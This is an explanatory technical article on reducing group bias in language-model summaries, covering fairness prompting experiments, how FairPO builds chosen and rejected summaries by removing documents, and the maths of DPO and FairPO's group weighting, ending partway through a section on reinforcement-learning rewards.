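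The older models' summaries differed somewhat between the male and female versions of a record, but less than Gemma's did. Gemma also used more direct language for men. In an example from *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, the summary for the male version described cognitive decline and fracture risk factually, while the summary for the female version recast the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Llama 3 showed no such differences, so a care provider could avoid much of this bias by choosing a different model, but could not assume that a newer model would be fairer.

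### Does asking for fairness help?

The simplest remedy is to add a request for fairness to the prompt. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tried this in *REFER* with three OpenAI models and two versions of Llama 3.1. They used 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split between two sides, and the rest had a three-to-one majority for one side or the other. By all their measures, a summary is fair if it represents each side in proportion to its share of the set.

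Adding "be fair with your output" to the prompt made almost no difference. With a plain prompt, 55% to 58% of the review summaries failed Zhang and colleagues' 80% test of proportional representation. With the request added, the failure rate changed by about one percentage point or less for four models and rose by two points for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling the model that it was an unbiased person had just as little effect.

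Earlier fairness prompts gave the model more information. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried stating the mix of groups in the prompt, which the user can only do if someone has already labelled every source document. A shopper who wants a summary of 500 reviews has no such labels. Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that labelled each document and asked for a fair summary. They reported which fairness score improved more, but not how much fairer the summaries became. They later used a fairness prompt as a baseline for FairPO.

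Huang and colleagues' method, frequency-framed prompting (REFER), instead has the model count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. The user only has to name the groups. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people often reason more accurately about "how many out of 100" than about probabilities.

On its own, the counting prompt raised the failure rate for four of the five models. It worked better with other instructions, such as telling the model to think step by step. The table gives the percentage of review summaries that failed.

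| Model | Plain prompt | Request to be fair | Step by step | Step by step with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.6 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.7 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 55.6 |

Counting reduced the failure rate by at most 3.7 points, and more than half of the summaries still failed. It did not help Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because small models are worse at following instructions with several steps. In one example, the 8B model skipped the count and called the reviews mixed, while the 70B model began, "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative." An opening like that is useful in itself because readers would otherwise have to infer the split from the balance of the text.

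Huang and colleagues also tested a prompt that stated the true counts, to see how much prompting could achieve with perfect information. This prompt produced the fairest summaries of all. Models' summaries are therefore unfair partly because the models do not work out the mix of opinions, or do not use it, unless the prompt supplies it.

On the political tweets, the failure rate was close to 66.7% for every model and almost every prompt. Summaries that always gave each side half the space would fail at this rate, because they would pass on the evenly split sets and fail on the two thirds of sets with a three-to-one majority. Their average shortfall would be 8.3%, close to the 8.6% to 8.8% that the models scored with the plain prompt. Either the models did split the space evenly whatever the mix of tweets, or the score could not distinguish the two sides' tweets. In the first case, the summaries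 failed only because the standard was proportional, and they would have been nearly perfect under equal representation.

Whether positive or negative reviews seem underrepresented also depends on the choice of standard. On a measure that classifies each sentence of the summary, the models' error with the plain prompt was 0.42 to 0.55 when most reviews were negative, but only 0.13 to 0.15 when most were positive. This suggests that the summaries sounded more favourable than the reviews, whereas Li and colleagues found that summaries leaned towards complaints.

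The same summary can be too favourable by proportional representation but too negative by Equal Coverage (EC), as the toaster summary was. A prompt that brings a summary's shares closer to those in the sources could therefore make EC worse.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* compares four fairness prompts on political news, using a medium-sized model from each family. The prompts are an instruction to avoid political bias, a statement that the model is an unbiased assistant, step-by-step guidance on representing several viewpoints, and the name and political leaning of each publisher. The step-by-step guidance improved the summaries most consistently, but no prompt helped every model on every measure. The prompts mainly changed the tone and the political balance. With these prompts, summaries from all three families also named fewer of the people and organisations in the sources, so some of the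 gain in balance came with a loss of coverage.

Supplying the publishers' leanings seemed to harm quality the most. For Llama 3 8B, ROUGE-1, measured here against the source articles, fell from 0.375 to 0.337, while the other three prompts scored between 0.361 and 0.368. These figures may be unreliable, because the published drop is exactly 0.038 for nearly every Llama and Qwen model, regardless of article order, and separate runs of different models would normally vary more.

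The researchers also tried reranking, in which every model in a family summarised the same articles and the largest one compared the summaries in pairs to choose the fairest. For Llama, this improved equal representation and left the other measures about the same. For Gemma, it improved proportional representation but made most of the other measures worse, and for Qwen it changed little. The researchers suspect that the largest Gemma model was too small to judge well. The instructions may also have contributed, because the judge had to reward both equal coverage of all viewpoints and emphasis that matched the sources. These goals conflict whenever one side has more articles.

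Neither the prompts nor the judge did much to bring the summaries' sentiment towards named people and organisations closer to that of the sources. In one example, the sources' mentions of Robert Mueller, who led the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election, were 95% neutral and 5% negative. In the summary, 67% were negative, with phrases such as "controversial Russia investigation". The researchers suggest that models encode sentiment too deeply for a prompt to change it, but they did not test this. Scores on this measure may also be hard to improve. A summary that mentions Mueller three times cannot match the sources' 5%, because a single negative mention makes it 33% negative.

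## How are the chosen and rejected summaries produced?

Prompts did little to make summaries fairer, but Li and colleagues could also change the models themselves. To build preference pairs for this, they needed sets of documents in which each document's group was known, several summaries of each set, and a way to rank those summaries.

### The labelled reviews and tweets

Ni's *Amazon Review Data (2018)* contains 233.1 million reviews from May 1996 to October 2018, along with their star ratings. Li and colleagues dropped reviews that had no rating or weren't in English, and made sets of eight reviews of the same product. The sentiment labels come from the star ratings, so no manual labeling was needed.

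Labelling tweets takes more work. *Ideology Takes Multiple Looks* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced MITweet, a collection of 12,594 English tweets on 14 disputed topics, such as abortion, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Liu and colleagues divided political ideology into 12 facets, including military force, economic equality and personal rights, because the same tweet can lean left on one question and right on another. For each facet, annotators decided whether the tweet expressed a view and, if so, whether the view was left, centre or right. The 56 annotators included graduate students in social science and communications. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority decided the label. Liu and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the labelled tweets because the annotators disagreed too much.

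FairPO needs a single label per tweet, so Li and colleagues counted a tweet as left if it was left on most facets, right if it was right on most, and centre otherwise. These labels don't always match everyday politics. Liu and colleagues treat the defence of individual rights as right-leaning, no matter whose rights they are. Personal rights is also the most common facet, and 3,104 of the 3,516 tweets that touch on it are labelled "right". A tweet that only defends a woman's right to an abortion could therefore be labelled "right" too. The centre group can include tweets that lean left on one facet and right on another, as well as centrist ones. So a summary that covers the three groups evenly may not balance what most readers would call left and right.

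The stance labels are simpler and come from *SemEval-2016 Task 6*, in which Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) collected tweets about six targets: atheism, concern about climate change, the feminist movement, the legalisation of abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They searched for hashtags such as #HillNo, then deleted them so that annotators had to infer the stance from the remaining text. For each tweet, at least eight crowd workers judged whether the author supported the target, opposed it or did neither. Mohammad and colleagues kept the 4,870 tweets on which at least 60% of the workers agreed, of which about 3,600 support or oppose the target.

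People can take a side in a tweet without mentioning the target. About 30% of the Clinton tweets do not name her. One says only that Benghazi "must be answered for" and adds a hashtag supporting Jeb Bush, and the annotators inferred from this that its writer opposed Clinton. Two tweets in the same group may therefore share little content for a summary to cover.

### From labelled documents to training sets

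Li and colleagues first split the tweets on each topic or target into two halves, one for training and the other for validation and testing. Within each half, they clustered tweets on the same topic by TF-IDF similarity, which measures how many words two texts share, giving more weight to rare words. They then divided the clusters into sets of 20 tweets for ideology and 30 for stance. The tweets in a set about abortion, for example, might all mention the same court ruling.

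Each of the three collections provides 1,000 sets for training, 300 for validation (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and 300 for testing. The sets were drawn by stratified sampling, so each value dominates an equal share of them. For instance, a third of the review sets are mostly negative.

The mix matters because, in Li and colleagues' earlier tests on Amazon reviews, a single model's average Equal Coverage (EC) score varied by 0.010 to 0.023 depending on which sentiment was in the majority. For some models, this variation was more than a quarter of their overall average. Without stratification, the training sets might consist mostly of well-liked products, and the model would have little training in summarising products that most buyers disliked.

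The tweet collections are small for the number of sets drawn from them. A thousand sets of 30 would take 30,000 tweets without repeats, but half of the stance collection contains only about 1,800 tweets that take a side, so each training tweet must appear in about 17 sets on average. In the ideology collection, the average is about three. There are plenty of reviews, since 1,600 sets of eight take only 12,800 of the 233 million. Splitting the tweets into halves keeps the training tweets out of the test set, but the test set covers the same topics and can share tweets with the validation set.

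Stance is also correlated with subject. Only about 26 of the 564 tweets on climate change deny that it is a real concern. Each half would contain about 13 of them, too few for a majority in a set of 30. The sets of mostly opposing tweets must therefore be about other targets, such as atheism or Clinton.

### Sampling three summaries and ranking them

The simplest way to make a pair is to have the model summarise the same documents several times. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the summaries differ. The developer takes three summaries, calculates the EC of each, and marks the one with the lowest EC (the fairest) as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected. Li and colleagues used this method for the ordinary DPO models they compared with FairPO.

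Sampling both outputs from one model is common practice, and *DCRM* (2025) traces it to the original work on DPO. In a recent version described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses per prompt, scored them with another language model, and paired the best with the worst. For pairs meant to teach helpfulness, they required the best response to score above 6 and to beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to prefer responses for their length.

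The simple recipe can produce summaries that are too alike. Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to 0.6. The LLM-jp-4 developers used 1.0, which gives more varied outputs. If a model is consistently biased towards complaints, all three of its summaries are likely to be too. Their EC scores might be 0.071, 0.073 and 0.074, so a small error by the entailment model could determine which summary is chosen.

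*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in training a model to be harmless. In one example, a user wants to insult someone publicly, and both of the model's replies go along with it. The scoring model still rated one reply as better, with probability 0.58 against 0.42. The paper argues that when pairs are this close, label errors can outweigh what the model should learn. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion mathematically: if the chosen and rejected outputs are very similar overall, a model trained with DPO learns little or nothing from them.

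Yang and colleagues generated the two outputs in each pair from different prompts. The prompts were worded almost identically, except that one asked for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one. They labeled the reply to the harmless prompt as chosen, without scoring either reply. When a model with 7 billion parameters produced the pairs, people rated the resulting system as more harmless than one trained on same-prompt pairs, with average ratings of 5.62 and 3.38. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were closer, at 4.71 and 4.29. Using contrasting prompts may therefore matter less when the model that generates and scores the pairs is more capable.

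This trick would be harder to use for fairness, because asking a model for a fair summary barely changes what it writes. FairPO instead keeps the request the same and changes the documents the model summarizes.

### Removing documents to create a contrast

FairPO also makes three summaries of each set, but two of them leave out some of the documents:

1. The model summarises the full set. A program calculates each group's average coverage and finds the most overrepresented and most underrepresented groups.
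2. The program removes 10% of the documents, picked at random from the overrepresented group, and the model summarises the rest.
3. The program restores those documents, removes 10% from the underrepresented group instead, and the model writes a third summary.
4. The program calculates the EC of all three summaries against the full set. The summary with the lowest EC becomes the chosen one, and the summary with the highest becomes the rejected one.

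Removing documents from the overrepresented group should make the summary fairer, because the model has less of that group's content to draw on, while removing documents from the underrepresented group should make the imbalance worse. Neither result is certain, so FairPO ranks the summaries by score instead of assuming which one is fairest.

Here is an invented example with 20 tweets about an energy crisis. Of the ten left-leaning tweets, six blame oil companies' profits and four want more wind and solar power. Of the five centrist tweets, three want the government to release oil from its reserves and two want the parties to agree on a joint plan. Of the five right-leaning tweets, two want more drilling and three blame environmental rules for closing refineries. As in the kettle example, the entailment model gives 0.9 when a tweet supports a fact and 0 otherwise. Each summary contains four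 facts, so a tweet that supports one of them has a coverage probability of 0.9 / 4 = 0.225.

The model's first summary mentions profits, wind and solar, the reserves and drilling. It covers all ten left-leaning tweets, three of the five centrist ones and two of the five right-leaning ones. The left group's average coverage is 0.056 above the overall average, the centre group's is 0.034 below it, and the right group's is 0.079 below it. So the left is the most overrepresented group and the right is the most underrepresented.

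The program removes two left-leaning tweets, ten per cent of the 20, and both happen to be about wind and solar. With only two tweets about wind and solar left, the model leaves that point out and mentions the refineries instead. The program then puts the two tweets back and removes the two right-leaning tweets about drilling. This time, the model replaces drilling with the joint plan, and the summary contains nothing from the right.

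| Tweets the model read | Facts in the summary | Left | Centre | Right | All tweets | EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | Profits, wind and solar, reserves, drilling | 0.225 | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0.169 | 0.056 |
| 18, without two from the left | Profits, reserves, drilling, refineries | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.225 | 0.158 | 0.038 |
| 18, without two from the right | Profits, wind and solar, reserves, joint plan | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.094 |

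The summary written without two left-leaning tweets has the lowest EC and becomes the chosen one, while the summary written without two right-leaning tweets is rejected. The program compares every summary with all 20 tweets, so the chosen summary loses coverage for leaving out wind and solar, even though the model's input lacked two of the four tweets on the subject.

Real cases would be less tidy than this example. If the two tweets removed from the left had both been about profits, four others would still have made the same point, and the summary might not have changed. Removing a tenth of the documents has less effect when a group's documents repeat the same points. Even so, tuning on pairs made this way gave a lower average EC than tuning on pairs from plain sampling for all three models that Li and colleagues tested.

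### What happens to very small groups?

Removing documents from a very small group could eliminate it. If only two of the 20 tweets leaned right, taking out both would leave the model with no right-leaning content. FairPO therefore removes documents only from groups that make up more than 10% of the set, which in this case would be the left and centre groups. If 17 tweets were from the left, two from the centre and one from the right, only the left group would qualify. FairPO would then remove two different random samples of left-leaning tweets, and the contrast between the summaries would depend mostly on chance.

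The rule always leaves at least one document in each group for tweets, but it may not for reviews. One review out of eight is 12.5% of the set, so a group with a single review passes the test. However, 10% of eight is 0.8, and if the program rounds this up to one, it could remove that group's only review. Li and colleagues do not say how they round.

### Labels are needed only in training

The program uses the group labels twice, first to decide which documents to remove and then to calculate EC. Unlike prompts that state the mix of opinions, the tuned model does not need labels. A shopping site could give it eight unlabelled reviews and the usual request for a summary of around 50 words.

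Reviews come with star ratings that can serve as labels, but a developer tuning a model on tweets or complaints to a council would have to pay annotators or rely on a classifier to label them. The developer would also need a labelled test set to check whether the tuning had worked.

No person compares the summaries in a pair or looks for mistakes in the entailment checks used to score them. If each summary contains eight facts, scoring three summaries of 20 tweets takes 480 checks, or 480,000 for 1,000 sets. A pair with the wrong summary marked as chosen is still used for training, and Li and colleagues describe no minimum gap in EC like the 2-point rule for LLM-jp-4. Mislabeled pairs are a bigger risk for the tweets about a target, where EC scores vary much less than for reviews.

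### Training on summaries of slightly different documents

In training, the model receives the full set of documents along with the chosen and rejected summaries. The model wrote only one of the three summaries from the full set, so every pair contains at least one that it wrote from a shorter list. In the energy example, it wrote both from shorter lists.

This mismatch is mostly harmless. Any opinion that the model found in 18 tweets is also in the full 20, so the summary doesn't report opinions that nobody expressed. Statements about numbers are riskier. "Half of the tweets are left-leaning" may be true of the full 20 tweets but not of the 18 that remain after the program removes two left-leaning ones. "All users like the battery" could become false when the program restores a complaint. EC is not designed to detect such errors, so a summary with a wrong count could still be chosen.

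The mismatch also serves a purpose. Left-leaning tweets dominate the full set of 20, so the model might rarely write the fairer summary from it. Removing two of those tweets makes that summary more likely, and training then teaches the model to write something like it from the full set.

### The discarded summary

FairPO discards the summary with the middle EC. Li and colleagues say they followed common practice in keeping the two that differ most, and they suggest using all three in future work. In the energy example, the middle summary could be rejected in a pair with the fairest summary (an EC gap of 0.019) or chosen in a pair with the least fair (a gap of 0.038). These gaps are smaller than the 0.056 in the pair FairPO keeps, so errors by the entailment model would be more likely to reverse the ranking.

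*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tests a wider range of pairs, though not for fairness. For each prompt, it selects seven responses: the best, the worst, and five at regular steps around the average score. It forms all 21 possible pairs and trains a separate model on each kind of pair. Studies disagree on how far apart the two outputs should be. Pan and colleagues cite two that found larger gaps better and two that favoured moderate ones.

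Experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the size of the gap between it and the rejected one. Results improved consistently when they improved only the chosen responses, but barely changed when they varied only the rejected ones. If the same is true of fairness, FairPO benefits more from making the best summary fairer than from making the rejected one less fair. Sampling more than three summaries would raise the chance of finding a very fair one, but would require more generation and scoring.

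Choosing the summary with the lowest EC also ignores which side it favours. The first energy summary favours the left, while the chosen one favours the right, covering all five right-leaning tweets but only six of the ten left-leaning ones. If the chosen summaries leaned right in most of the 1,000 training sets, ordinary DPO could replace one consistent bias with another.

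## How does training use the pairs?

Ordinary DPO uses each pair only to make the chosen summary more likely and the rejected one less likely. FairPO also weights each summary according to which groups it favours, so that tuning does not replace one consistent bias with another.

### The DPO loss

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let $D$ be a set of documents, $S_c$ the chosen summary and $S_r$ the rejected one. Then $\pi_\theta(S\mid D)$ is the probability that the model in training writes summary $S$ from $D$, where $\theta$ are the parameters that training changes, and $\pi_{ref}(S\mid D)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before tuning.

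DPO combines these probabilities into a reward margin:

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_c\mid D)}{\pi_{ref}(S_c\mid D)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_r\mid D)}{\pi_{ref}(S_r\mid D)}$$

Each fraction shows how much likelier a summary has become since training began, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. The margin is positive if training has favoured the chosen summary over the rejected one. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

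$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as $m$ grows.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has made the chosen summary 148 times more likely and the rejected summary 148 times less likely. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so $m$ = 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, and the loss for this pair is 0.31. For a 50-word summary, a 148-fold increase makes each word only about 10% more likely on average.

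Some summaries are improbable from the start, for instance because they are long. Dividing by the reference model's probability makes the margin reflect only what training has changed. A larger $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model, because the two log-ratios need to differ by less to give the same margin. For a margin of 1, they need to differ by 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

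### Where the loss comes from

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on learning from human feedback, derives the loss from the older method that trains a separate reward model. That method looks for a model whose outputs earn a high reward $r(D,S)$ without moving far from the reference model, with $\beta$ setting the penalty for moving. The best possible model has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(S\mid D)=\frac{1}{Z(D)}\,\pi_{ref}(S\mid D)\,e^{\,r(D,S)/\beta}$$

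The optimal model takes the reference model's probabilities, raises them for summaries with high rewards, and divides by $Z(D)$ so that they add up to one. Nobody can calculate $Z(D)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible summary. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

$$r(D,S)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(S\mid D)}{\pi_{ref}(S\mid D)}+\beta\log Z(D)$$

Both summaries in a pair are of the same documents $D$, so $Z(D)$ cancels when the reward for $S_r$ is subtracted from the reward for $S_c$, leaving the margin $m$. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers $S_c$ to $S_r$ is $\sigma(m)$. Minimising the loss makes the rankings in the training data as probable as possible under this model.

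For group bias, a program ranks the summaries in each pair by their Equal Coverage (EC) scores, which show how much fairer one summary is as well as which one is fairer. DPO uses only the ranking, so it treats a pair with EC scores of 0.071 and 0.074 the same way as a pair with scores of 0.04 and 0.12.

### Which pairs change the model most?

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the parameters. For one pair, it is

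$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=\sigma(-m)\,\beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(S_r\mid D)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(S_c\mid D)\big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases a quantity fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which makes the chosen summary more probable and the rejected one less probable.

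The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 once the margin reaches 1, and 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the margin is −1, meaning the model has moved the wrong way on this pair, the factor is 0.73. The largest steps therefore come from pairs that the model does not yet separate. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could cause a language model to degenerate.

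The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the margin can grow even if the chosen summary becomes 148 times less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a much larger factor. Lambert shows this pattern in a small model, OLMo 1B, where the margin widened during training while the probability of the chosen responses drifted down. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which here would be summaries that no program has scored for fairness. A growing margin therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will write fairer summaries.

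### Why can DPO leave a consistent lean?

The DPO loss has no term for groups, so fairness affects training only through the labels "chosen" and "rejected". These labels depend on EC, which doesn't measure which side a summary favours. DPO gives two pairs with the same margin equal weight, even if one chosen summary leans left, the other leans right, and 900 of the 1,000 chosen summaries already lean right.

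DPO can still improve Coverage Parity (CP) as a side effect. If every summary had an EC of zero, no group would have a gap in any summary, and CP would be zero too. But tuning only shrinks the gaps, and the remaining gaps can still favor the same groups in most summaries.

To correct this, Li and colleagues needed to know during training which groups the model tends to favour. For each summary, they add up the coverage differences of all the documents in group $k$:

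$$C_k(D,S)=\sum_{d_i:\,a_i=k}c(d_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the group label of document $d_i$, and $c(d_i)$ is the difference between its coverage probability and the average for the set, as in CP. In the energy example, the chosen summary scores −0.23 for the left, −0.11 for the centre and +0.34 for the right. The rejected summary scores +0.56, +0.28 and −0.84. A summary's scores always add up to zero, so it can favour one group only at the expense of another.

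FairPO then keeps two running estimates for each group. $O(k)$ is the average amount by which recent summaries overrepresent group $k$, counting only the summaries that do so:

$$O(k)=\frac{\sum_{S\in T_k^{+}}q(S)\,|C_k(D,S)|}{\sum_{S\in T_k^{+}}q(S)},\qquad q(S)=\frac{\pi_\theta(S\mid D)}{|S|}$$

$T_k^{+}$ is the set of chosen and rejected summaries from recent training steps for which $C_k(D,S)$ is positive. For each summary, $q(S)$ is its influence on the average and $|S|$ is its length. $U(k)$ estimates underrepresentation using the same formula for the summaries with a negative $C_k(D,S)$.

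All the summaries in the pairs date from before tuning. Multiplying by $\pi_\theta(S\mid D)$ gives more weight to summaries the model is still likely to write, so the estimates can reflect the model's changes during tuning without generating new summaries.

The program also reduces the influence of older summaries by multiplying their weight by a discount factor after each step. Li and colleagues set this factor to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 and 0.5 for Mistral and Gemma 2. At 0.5, the latest step supplies about half of the total weight and the one before it about a quarter. Each step uses 16 pairs, so the estimate of corpus-level fairness depends mainly on a few dozen of the 1,000 document sets.

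The formula has two weaknesses. The first is that the probabilities of whole summaries vary enormously. If each word of one 50-word summary is 20% less likely than the matching word of another, the whole summary is about 70,000 times less likely. If the formula were applied as written, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the most probable recent summary, and dividing by length hardly changes this.

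The other weakness is that $O(k)$ and $U(k)$ measure the size of imbalances but not their frequency. Suppose that, of ten equally probable summaries, nine overrepresent the negative reviews by 0.1 each and one underrepresents them by 0.2. Then $O$ is 0.1 and $U$ is 0.2, so FairPO treats negative reviews as underrepresented. CP pools all ten summaries, and their total is +0.7, which means that negative reviews get too much coverage overall. FairPO's weights would then push the model in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this was not the usual case, since CP fell for all three models they tuned.

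### From estimates to weights

FairPO gives each summary its own weight, $w_c$ for the chosen summary and $w_r$ for the rejected one. It first calculates an intermediate weight for every group:

$$w_{c,k}=\frac{2}{1+\big(O(k)/U(k)\big)^{C_k(D,S_c)/\tau}}\qquad\qquad w_{r,k}=\frac{2}{1+\big(U(k)/O(k)\big)^{C_k(D,S_r)/\tau}}$$

The summary's weight is the average over all the groups. Li and colleagues normalise the $C_k$ in the exponents by rescaling the positive sums and the negative sums separately across the training data, so that summaries with larger imbalances get weights further from 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strong the effect is, and is unrelated to the temperature that controls the randomness of word choice.

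Suppose that $\tau$ is 1 and that a group's $U$ is twice its $O$, so the model has tended to neglect it. A chosen summary that favours the group, with a normalised value of +1, gets an intermediate weight of 2 / (1 + 0.5) = 1.33. A chosen summary that disfavours the group, with a value of −1, gets 2 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. These weights are swapped for rejected summaries, so one that favours the group gets 0.67 and one that disfavours it gets 1.33. Training therefore most strongly encourages chosen summaries that counter the neglect and discourages rejected summaries that add to it.

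An intermediate weight lies between 0 and 2. It is 1 if the group's $O$ and $U$ are equal, or if the summary covers the group exactly as much as the average document does.

The energy example shows how the groups combine. Suppose recent summaries have favoured the left, so that $O$ is twice $U$ for the left, $O$ equals $U$ for the centre, and $U$ is twice $O$ for the right. For simplicity, the table sets every normalised value to +1 or −1.

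| Group | Chosen summary: value | Intermediate weight | Rejected summary: value | Intermediate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | 1.33 | +1 | 1.33 |
| Centre | −1 | 1.00 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Right | +1 | 1.33 | −1 | 1.33 |
| Average | | 1.22 | | 1.22 |

The chosen summary leans right and the rejected one leans left, so the pair helps to correct the leftward lean of recent summaries and counts for 22% more than it would in DPO. If recent summaries had favoured the right instead, both weights would be 0.78. The model would still learn to prefer the fairer summary, but more weakly, because that summary would add to the existing lean.

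The two weights differ when both summaries lean the same way, which is likely to be common if the model has a consistent bias. If both energy summaries had favoured the left after a run of left-leaning summaries, the chosen one would get a weight of 0.78 and the rejected one 1.22. The model would then move away from the rejected summary faster than it moved towards the chosen one.

A higher temperature $\tau$ makes all these effects smaller. At $\tau = 2$, the weights of 1.33 and 0.67 become 1.17 and 0.83, and at $\tau = 3$ they become 1.12 and 0.88. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1 on the tweets labelled by ideology. On Amazon reviews they used 2 for Mistral and 1 for the other models, and on the tweets labelled by stance, 3 for Mistral and 2 for the others.

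### Why are the weights outside the DPO loss?

FairPO applies the weights in an objective of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FairPO}=\sigma(-m)\,\beta\left(w_r\log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_r\mid D)}{\pi_{ref}(S_r\mid D)}-w_c\log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_c\mid D)}{\pi_{ref}(S_c\mid D)}\right)$$

The program recalculates $\sigma(-m)$ at every step but treats it as a constant when it works out the gradient. The reference probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out, which leaves

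$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{FairPO}=\sigma(-m)\,\beta\,\big[w_r\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(S_r\mid D)-w_c\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(S_c\mid D)\big]$$

If both weights are 1, this is the DPO gradient. Li and colleagues started from that gradient and designed an objective whose gradient includes the weights but leaves $\sigma(-m)$ unchanged.

It might seem simpler to put the weights inside the DPO loss, next to the two logarithms. The gradient would then contain the same bracket, but the factor in front would be $\sigma(-m')$, with a distorted margin:

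$$m'=\beta w_c\log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_c\mid D)}{\pi_{ref}(S_c\mid D)}-\beta w_r\log\frac{\pi_\theta(S_r\mid D)}{\pi_{ref}(S_r\mid D)}$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, $w_c$ is 0.78 and $w_r$ is 1.22, and that training has raised the log-probability of both summaries by 10. The model has not learned to separate them, so $m$ is 0 and the factor should be 0.5. But $m'$ is −0.44, which gives a factor of 0.61, as if the model had shifted toward the rejected summary. If both log-probabilities had fallen by 10, $m'$ would be +0.44 and the factor 0.39, as if the model had shifted toward the chosen summary. Li and colleagues' objective avoids this distortion, and it also gave fairer summaries on average than the version with the weights inside.

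Unequal weights have a drawback in both versions. Two summaries of the same documents often begin with the same words. In DPO, the push towards those words in the chosen summary and the push away from them in the rejected summary cancel out. With weights of 0.78 and 1.22, the push away is stronger, so the model becomes less likely to write the shared opening, even though it has nothing to do with fairness. Any damage was probably slight, because Li and colleagues' automatic checks found no general loss of quality.

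### Weighting pairs by the size of the gap

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, use the information about size that DPO discards. They multiply the loss for each pair by a weight that grows with the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{wDPO}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\beta_2\,g)\,\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

In OPTune, $g$ is the difference between the scores that a reward model gives to the chosen and rejected responses, and $\beta_2$ sets how quickly the weight rises. OPTune was designed for general instruction-following and for training in rounds, where the model writes new responses after each round. Generating responses took about 72% of the time, so OPTune regenerated only the lowest-scoring ones and reused the rest. This made training 1.27 to 1.56 times as fast.

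Li and colleagues adapted the weighting as an alternative to FairPO. They made the pairs by plain sampling and used the gap in EC as $g$. If $\beta_2$ were 50, a pair with an EC gap of 0.056, like the one in the energy example, would get a weight of 0.94, while a near-tie with a gap of 0.003 would get 0.54. Giving near-ties less weight is sensible because the entailment model is most likely to have ranked them wrongly. However, the weight never falls below 0.5, so doubtful pairs still count at least half as much as clear ones.

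The size of the gap also doesn't show its direction, so OPTune would give the energy pair the same weight whether earlier summaries had favoured the left or the right. FairPO's weights depend on direction but not on the EC gap between the two summaries. The two weightings could in principle be multiplied together.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) leave the weight of each pair unchanged but require a larger margin $m$ when one output is much better. They replace $\log\sigma(m)$ with $\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$, where the offset $\Delta$ grows with the difference in scores. With an offset of 1, a pair's gradient factor starts at 0.73 instead of 0.5 and falls to 0.5 when the margin reaches 1. In their summarisation experiment, which based the offset on human ratings of quality, their model's summaries beat human-written ones more often on average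 than a DPO-tuned model's did. They did not test the method on group bias.

### Rewarding balance directly

Before FairPO, researchers had tried to reduce group bias by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a summary, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to write summaries that earn high rewards. Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, rewarded summaries whose overall sentiment matched that of the reviews:

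$$R_P(x,\hat{y})=-\big|\,\mathrm{polarity}(\hat{y})-\mathrm{polarity}(x)\,\big|$$

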